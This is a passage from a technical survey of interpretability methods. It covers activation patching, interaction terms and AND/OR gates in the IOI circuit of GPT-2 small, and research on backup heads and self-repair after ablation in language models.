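A model with two heads shows how INT relates to mechanism. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Under OR, the logit difference is 1 if at least one head outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Noising A leaves B at 1, so the logit difference stays at 1 and the NIE is 0. Denoising A raises the logit difference from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

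If heads A and B combine as an AND, the logit difference is 1 only when both output 1. Noising A reduces it to 0, while denoising A has no effect because B still outputs 0. If the logit difference is instead the average of the two outputs, noising or denoising either head changes it by 0.5, whatever the other head outputs.

| Rule | Noising A (NIE) | Denoising A (PIE) | INT of A | Noising A and B together | Cross-interaction of A and B |
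|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who noises one head at a time would miss both heads of an OR, since either head alone is enough to produce the behavior. If the two heads' contributions add instead, both heads are visible to noising and to denoising. A second route to the same answer therefore hides a head from noising only if it makes up for the loss of that head.

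The AND and OR interpretations of patching predate the formula for INT. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treated noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. They suggested that redundant backup heads resemble an OR and a head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND.

They illustrated the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the contrast prompt consists of random words, noising finds the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, while the head's clean output doesn't help when a random word replaces "Peace". Denoising therefore tends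 to favour components late in a chain.

The last column of the table measures a different interaction. The cross-interaction (xINT) of two heads is the effect of noising both minus the sum of their separate noising effects:

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(A, B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

Cross-interaction and INT have opposite sign conventions. INT is a head's effect with the rest of the model clean minus its effect with the rest at contrast values, while cross-interaction is the head's effect with its partner ablated minus its effect with the partner intact. Overlap between two heads therefore gives a negative INT and a positive cross-interaction. The two values are exact opposites in the two-head model, but in a real model neither can be calculated from the other, because INT measures how a head's effect depends on the rest of the model and cross-interaction measures how it depends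 on one partner.

### How the IOI heads score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. They used the same kind of contrast prompt as Wang and colleagues, with three unrelated names, but patched from one prompt at a time instead of averaging. No single prompt produces an average activation, so an average gives no contrast run from which to calculate a PIE. These are the results for nine heads, in units of logit difference:

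| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
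| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect in the model under denoising, but almost nine-tenths of that effect disappears under noising. Noising head 9.6 even improves the logit difference, by 0.473, so a ranking by noising puts this head, one of the three name movers, just above the two negative name movers at the bottom of the list. Path patching had found a large drop for head 9.9 because it changed only the head's direct contribution to the output and kept later heads from responding, whereas in these runs they could respond.

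Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four rank lower under noising. They rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by PIE but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by NIE.

Denoising fails on the other half of the circuit. Nine of the circuit's 26 heads are previous-token, duplicate-token or induction heads. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. The S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first among all heads by noising and 133rd by denoising.

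Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that a signal about repetition has nothing to act on in the contrast prompt, which has no repeated name. The missing names probably matter too, because these heads act by directing the name movers' attention, and a name mover cannot copy "Mary" from a prompt that does not contain it. Restoring a name mover's own output adds "Mary" directly to the residual stream, so denoising credits the name movers with a result that depended on several earlier heads.

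Neither ranking is therefore the true one, and removing INT from the noising score recovers some missing heads but misses others. PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. The average over 1,000 pairs is still precise, but a score from a handful of prompts could be far from it.

### Which heads interact with which

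INT measures how a head interacts with everything else at once, so it cannot identify the other component involved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for partners by measuring cross-interaction. Wang and colleagues had discovered the backup heads by disabling the name movers, so the natural expectation is that each backup head matters more when the name movers are gone. Adding each backup head's cross-interaction with the three name movers to its NIE gives its effect in that situation:

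| Backup head | INT | NIE, name movers intact | NIE, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.37 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | +0.18 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| 10.6 | −0.13 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 11.9 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 10.2 | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative INT, which suggests redundancy, but they contribute about the same amount with or without the name movers. They probably overlap with other parts of the model instead. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 have INT close to zero, but their contributions change a lot when the name movers are removed, and head 11.2 switches from hurting the task to helping it. The sign of INT would therefore have been a poor predictor of which heads take over.

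A small change to the OR example shows how INT can be 0 for a backup head. Suppose head B writes nothing on the clean prompt and writes the answer only if an experimenter disables head A. Because B's clean output is empty, noising B removes nothing and denoising it restores nothing. B's PIE, NIE and INT are therefore all 0, although its cross-interaction with A is +1. In a true OR, both heads normally write the answer, so denoising detects both.

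Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup head and a head that does nothing at all can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone, so no score built from those three can separate them. They instead remove a chosen set of heads first, then measure how much each remaining head's ablation effect changes. They prove that this change equals the sum of all the interactions, in pairs and in larger groups, between that head and the removed set. Researchers therefore don't have to test every combination of heads, but they do have to choose which set to remove.

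Gong and colleagues set head outputs to zero instead of patching them, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. Removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head separately.

The other groups in the IOI circuit only partly fit the AND and OR account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All 36 pairs had negative cross-interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503, meaning that each head has a smaller effect once its partner is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda's AND reading predicts this for heads in a chain.

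The S-inhibition heads also don't fit that pattern when paired with the negative name movers. All eight of these pairs have positive cross-interaction because a negative name mover lowers the logit of the right name, and lowers it less when an S-inhibition head is missing. Without head 8.6, for example, the NIE of head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of head 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Positive cross-interaction would indicate an OR if both heads helped with the task, but the two heads here are not substitutes.

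The negative name movers and the induction heads both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Labelling heads AND or OR from INT alone would put these two very different relationships in the same class. The AND/OR reading works when every component pushes towards the answer, so interpreting the sign also requires knowing which way each head pushes.

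Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the same measurement on another task, where no one had tested groups of components before, and found an overlap between MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. An earlier account of this behaviour described the first MLPs mostly as a chain. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The layer 2 MLP also overlapped with the layer 3 MLP, while most of the other pairs behaved like links in a chain.

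### Interactions in larger sets

Cross-interactions exist among three or more heads as well as between pairs. The effect of noising a whole set is the sum of the heads' PIEs, their INTs, and one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure individually, but researchers can still measure the total. Ablating the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Surprisingly, ablating all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

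The cause is an interaction between the circuit and the 118 heads outside it:

$$\underbrace{3.68}_{\text{all heads}} \approx \underbrace{4.75}_{\text{circuit}} + \underbrace{1.44}_{\text{other heads}} \underbrace{-\, 2.52}_{\text{cross-interaction}}$$

Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. The other heads therefore help the model when the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when it doesn't. The standard test of a circuit ablates everything outside it while the circuit is still running, so it misses this reversal.

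Pairwise scores can be misleading even for three components. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If random values replace any one input, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the output. All three inputs are essential, yet some standard interaction scores are exactly 0 for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4, which a reader could mistake for real pairwise overlap or cooperation.

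Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting three numbers for each component instead of one signed score. They calculate the component's contribution in every combination of the other components. Uniqueness is the smallest contribution, the amount the component always adds. Redundancy is its contribution on its own minus the smallest, and synergy is its largest contribution minus its contribution on its own. They calculated these exactly for ten IOI heads, which have 1,024 combinations. Head 9.6 had negative uniqueness, so it made the prediction worse in at least one combination. This agrees with the negative NIE and large positive PIE that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the head, although the two studies score the output differently. The number of combinations doubles with each added head, so exact calculation is infeasible for a whole model.

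### The contrast prompt and the choice of model

How often do noising and denoising disagree this badly? Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all heads on several tasks, using exact patching throughout. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlations were:

| Task | Contrast prompt | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Changes one word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
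| IOI | Swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Changes one pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (years) | Replaces the last two digits of the starting year with 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Uses three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows use the same model and task, so the contrast prompt alone explains the drop from 0.919 to 0.509. Similar prompts change the head and its bypass only slightly, which keeps INT small. Correlations were even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. Heads with almost no effect may partly explain these low values, but in GPT-2 small the scores of individual heads show that the disagreement on IOI extends to the most important heads.

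Choosing contrast prompts that make the two methods agree would hide part of the mechanism on IOI. When the contrast prompt swaps the names, one name still occurs twice in both prompts, and noising leaves all four induction heads out of its top 26. When the contrast prompt uses three unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second. Heimersheim and Nanda had already listed contrast prompts for IOI by what each one reveals. For example, exchanging the roles of the two names traces the identity and position of the indirect object, while replacing the repeated name with a third one traces whether the model detects the repetition. They recommend small changes for exploring a circuit and a wide range of changes for confirming that it is complete.

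Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large INT is a warning that a score depends on the contrast prompt and that single-head rankings may miss something. They also admit that the IOI circuit is a favourable case because its groups of heads have distinct functions, which other researchers had already established by ablating groups. Where functions are spread across many heads, each head's INT would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

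### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to connections between components and builds a search method on it. It treats a receiving component and its incoming connections as a gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate adds its inputs, like the average in the two-head example.

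Their proof covers which inputs noising and denoising can find in each type of gate. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing because the other input is still clean. A greedy search, which tests connections in turn and permanently deletes any that seem unimportant, will therefore delete the first input it tests. The second then becomes essential, so the search keeps it, and the order of testing determines which input ends up in the circuit. A gradient estimate such as EAP scores each connection with all the others intact, so it finds neither input. For AND gates the argument is the same with noising and denoising exchanged. In an ADDER gate each input has its own effect, so noising and denoising each find both inputs.

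Chen, Yang and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer toy transformer whose two heads each output 1. Applying $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ to the sum *s* of the outputs gives an AND, and applying $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-s)$ gives an OR, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On the OR version, EAP with noising found neither head. ACDC, a greedy search, and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, each found only one.

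A circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to do the task alone. But if a researcher deletes that circuit from the model, the other input keeps the gate working. For the deletion to remove the behaviour, the circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

The search method runs both noising and denoising and sorts connections by which one finds them. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To check these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measured how much the output distribution changed. Removing two AND connections changed it about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections changed the output much more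 than removing one.

The AND result is good evidence for the labels because the sorting didn't guarantee it. The result for single OR connections is weaker evidence, because a connection gets the OR label only if noising it already seemed unimportant.

They also tested the prediction that a search based on noising picks arbitrarily among OR inputs. They generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. On IOI with 1,000 connections, circuits found by noising alone differed on more connections than circuits found with the combined method, by 22 for ACDC, 90 for EdgePruning and 5 for EAP. This fits the theory, under which EAP with noising finds no OR inputs and so has none to choose between. Deleting the combined circuits from the model also damaged performance more than deleting the noising circuits, as expected if the combined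 circuits include more of the backup routes.

In the IOI circuits from ACDC, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from groups of heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from the same group, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. This is compatible with the negative cross-interactions between S-inhibition and induction heads, because the OR holds among the induction heads, while an induction head and the S-inhibition head it feeds form a chain.

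The labels depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses between important and unimportant connections. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabelled as AND. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. They found that this kept the errors acceptably low, but it remains an assumption. Applied to the IOI heads, the same rule would label head 9.9, with a PIE of 2.575 and an NIE of 0.294, an ADDER with a cut-off of 0.2 and an OR with a cut-off of 0.4. The mix of gates also varies with the search method. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of all three types, while EdgePruning finds far more ADDER connections, so the counts reflect both the method and the model.

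Chen, Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Their combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from noising alone, so they found it hard to show a practical advantage. Their analysis also assumes that the receiving component connects directly to the output, with no further gates in between. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of locating mechanisms in models that undergo further training, has since used the combined method to recover all three types of gate.

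## Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating a single head often changes a model's output very little. There are at least four possible explanations, including an OR gate. In the table below, A is the ablated head, and the numbers are contributions to the logit difference.

| Explanation | Before ablating A | After ablating A | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head does nothing | A adds 0 | Nothing changes | 0 |
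| Another head already does the same work | A and B both signal to head C, which adds 1 if it gets at least one signal | B still signals, so C adds 1 | 0 |
| A later head starts to work | A adds 1 and B adds 0 | B adds 1 | 0 |
| A later component stops opposing | A adds 1 and N subtracts 0.7 | N subtracts 0 | 0.3 |

In self-repair, a behaviour partly survives ablation because later components change their contributions. Only the last two rows are cases of self-repair, and they have different consequences. If B takes over, the ablation hides A's normal contribution. If N stops opposing A, the small drop is accurate for the pair, because A and N together added only 0.3. A's direct logit attribution of 1 then overstates how much the behaviour depends on A. An experimenter who records only the final output can't tell these cases apart.

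### From pruning to backup heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ablated BERT's heads one by one, and Voita and colleagues trained a mask for each head that could switch the head off, with a penalty that pushed the model to rely on fewer heads. Kadem and Zheng conclude from both studies that models can lose most of their heads without a catastrophic fall in performance.

This does not explain why a head is dispensable. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, as in an OR gate, removing heads one at a time misses both. Learned masks can drop one of two duplicate heads and keep the other. However, this selection happens during training, so the remaining heads may take on new work, and the smaller model may not solve the task the way the original did.

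Wang and colleagues came across compensation while checking their IOI circuit for missing parts. Most groups in the circuit contain several similar heads, so they disabled all three name movers at once to look for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with the name movers disabled and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effect "backup name movers".

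The label "backup" describes what the heads do after the knockout. In the undamaged model, four of them differ from name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity.

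### Later components that push back less

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

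"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when the layer was ablated. The drop was expected to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers, it was smaller. To find out why, the paper measured the direct contribution of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

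After the ablation, the late MLPs also changed, lowering the top answer's logit less than they normally do. Across all the prompts, the two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, but the balance between them shifted with depth. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs opposing the answer less, so the comparison to a Hydra regrowing its heads fits that layer poorly.

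McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two kinds of response are easy to confuse. Let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$, where *u* is the input and *x* is a component that normally equals *u*:

$$f = -x \;\; \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\; \text{(self-repair)}$$

Setting *x* to zero leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, at 0 under erasure and at *u* under self-repair. In the toy model, the value of *y* on the clean run distinguishes the two, but a real logit is a sum over many components, so researchers have to measure the later components one by one.

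McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, which hides what individual heads do. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail the role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, so the model can predict "war" instead. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

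The evidence comes from the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, a query that represents a prediction of the token matches the token's own key better than any other key. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head to these two behaviours, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. They don't explain when the head suppresses strongly or weakly.

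Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically, because head 10.7 has no prediction of "Mary" to suppress if the name movers no longer write it. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two negative name movers, which stopped opposing "Mary", accounted for 39% of the total change. The rest came from other later heads, including backup heads that had no large negative effect beforehand and that started supporting "Mary" through a different mechanism.

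### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on text of the kind that models see in training. They resample ablated one head at a time in several families of models, usually over a million tokens, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

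where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in many later layers of every model studied, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

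Part of the cause fits none of the four explanations. Heads in the last layer of the Pythia models have no attention layer or MLP after them, and some of them still showed self-repair. The reason is normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, and because the last normalisation divides by the vector's size, every other contribution grows. With *S* and *S'* for the divisor before and after the ablation,

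$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that *S/S'* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost two-fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they capped extreme values to get this figure and recommend treating it as a rough indication. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the experiment, since no other component took over the head's role or stopped counteracting it.

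They also traced some self-repair to neurons in the last MLP layer that counteract the head's effect, and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one late head contributed most, a single neuron often compensated for at least a tenth of the head's effect. But the neurons differed between prompts, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

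Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative account of backup heads. Several heads may respond to the same signal that a task needs doing, and the first to respond also writes a signal that the task is complete. Ablating that head leaves the original signal in place for a later head to act on. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this account. The account does not fit every head. Previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal.

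They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. They also thought it threatens circuit discovery less than it first appears to, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and partial repair won't hide them.

### A switch or a proportional response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, a later component that seems to compensate is always connected to the earlier one and responds in proportion to its signal. Ablation lowers that signal, so the later component's response changes without any component detecting damage or switching on.

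Their main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs in one attribute and has the opposite answer. In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation anywhere on the line between its value on a prompt *x* and its value on the partner *x'*:

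$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a(x) - a(x')}{2}$$

The dose, $\lambda$, sets the core's value. A dose of 1 leaves the core at its normal value, a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

Every ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose on this line, but the experimenter doesn't choose which. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the average, 4, is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which goes well past the partner's value. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. In practice, the average used in mean ablation can also miss the pair's midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues computed the dose that mean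 ablation gives to two name movers in the IOI circuit. It fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and for 40% with head 9.6.

To measure a later unit *r*, they hold the core at a dose, replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, and record how much the margin for the correct answer falls. (The core gets the mirror-image dose on the partner prompt.) The result is the unit's contribution $E_r$, which is positive if the unit supports the correct answer. Their law is that this contribution changes along a straight line:

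$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the gain $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and contributes less as that signal weakens. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

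One counterweight is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted line gives a contribution of −0.94 at a dose of 1, −0.22 at 0 and +0.51 at −1. An experimenter who saw only the first and last values might conclude that the neuron's contribution had changed sign as a form of self-repair. Intermediate doses are needed to distinguish a contribution that changes steadily from one that stays at −0.94 until some threshold and then jumps.

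Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. The gain was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, explained 65% to 91% of the variance in contributions at the new doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. The gain tended to be larger when the core's output weights pointed in a direction that the later unit reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

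### How much the dose law explains

The 68 reliable gains show that these units respond to the core, but not that a straight line describes their responses better than a curve would. Ahmad and colleagues checked this at the held-out doses. Interpolating linearly between the two neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature was small and hardly changed the estimated gains. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly proportional within this range, though a straight line only approximates them.

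The smoothness could also come from averaging, because each point on a line is a mean over hundreds of statements. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average could still slope gently. The data are therefore compatible with separate thresholds, though hard to reconcile with a single threshold shared by all statements.

IOI allows the most direct comparison with the earlier work. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make each partner prompt. Of the ten tested heads in later layers, where the core can affect them, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of these, head 11.6, is not in Wang and colleagues' published list of backup heads. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a gain of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest. Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 had the steepest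 slopes, with gains of −0.127 and −0.084.

Of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6 had gains too small to distinguish from zero. Head 11.10's response was nonlinear, but it became nearly linear when Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the core. This suggests that 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through 10.7.

These results fit copy suppression very well, but they are weaker evidence that backup heads work the same way. A negative gain means only that a head's contribution rises as the core's signal falls, which would also be true of a head that contributes nothing on the clean run and takes over gradually. The experiment might also never activate the backup heads. Both prompts in a pair require the model to copy a name, so at every dose the name movers still write whatever the two runs have in common. If backup heads activate only when there is a sign that no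 earlier head has copied a name, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, that sign might never appear.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a component that is inactive on the clean run and activates only under ablation. Such a component would contradict a single explanation, and it is easier to miss because the main results come from one task at one answer position. The researchers also picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the model. The law fails outside the range from −1 to 1, where the responses level off and where ordinary ablations often fall.

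Normalisation also complicates the claim. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. But Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two neurons between natural values. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output with its output on unrelated text, which is more likely to change the size of the final vector. The smaller figure is probably right for the dose experiments, but it doesn't replace the larger one for head ablation.

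The dose experiments give good evidence that many apparent repairs happen because components that normally oppose a signal oppose it less, in proportion to how much of the signal is lost. They do not show that all repairs work this way, and the evidence from IOI and normalisation still favours several causes.

### Redundancy and the training objective

McGrath and colleagues speculate that training produces spare capacity for damage that never happens in normal use because gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, which would favor models that work without it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, attributes the spare capacity to the usual training objective, which scores only the last layer's prediction. Earlier layers can then leave work to later ones, and several layers may end up doing similar jobs.

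Kerce tested this with two small transformers of six layers and six heads per layer. They had the same architecture, which differed from a standard one, and the same training text, written for grade-school pupils. One had the usual objective. The other also had to predict the next token from every earlier layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\, \mathcal{L}_\ell$$

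where $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the prediction loss at layer $\ell$. The extra terms changed where the work happened. The share of predictions that settled in the first two layers rose from 5% to 26%. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads, chosen for their attention patterns, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

| Task | Test cases | Per-layer supervision | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
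| Copying capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce's main claim is that per-layer supervision made ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger, but the evidence for those ratios is weak. The figure of 23 is a ratio of two averages whose confidence intervals both include zero, and the first two tasks have only 8 and 16 test cases. Another chart in the paper shows effects of −2.7% and −0.7% for capitalisation, a ratio of about 4. It also shows one case where the control lost more than the supervised model, 3.3% against 0.2% on gender, when Kerce ablated the heads that track names and other entities. The spread of effects on the pronoun puzzles is more convincing. The standard deviation across the 50 cases was 6.32% with per-layer supervision and 0.63% without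 it, so individual answers depended much more on the ablated heads in the supervised model.

If this result holds in larger models and across repeated training runs, weak ablation effects would be partly a product of how researchers train transformers, and a different objective could make the effects larger. The result would not show that ordinary models contain backup heads that become active only after other heads are ablated. Kerce ablated heads in layer 5, which is the last of the six layers if the numbering starts at zero, as in the formula above, so no later head could take over. The control's small effects must therefore come from ablated heads that contributed little, from other components that were already doing the same work, or from changes in the last MLP and normalisation. Kerce did not measure these separately.

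## What features add to head scores

Researchers can't tell what a head does from the size of its effect alone, even when no backup head disturbs the measurement. A score describes a head on one set of prompts, and the head may do something unrelated on others. Several heads may also share one job, so that none does anything recognisable by itself. Auxiliary features help with both problems because they describe what information passes through a head as well as how much.

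### One head, several jobs

The widest survey of head functions covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, which they joined end to end into one long vector. Each feature direction $v_f$ therefore consists of 12 slices, one for each head, and the relative length of a slice estimates how strongly its head writes the feature:

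$$\text{share}_{f,h} = \frac{\lVert v_{f,h} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert v_{f,k} \rVert}$$

For each head, researchers read the ten features with the largest share. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

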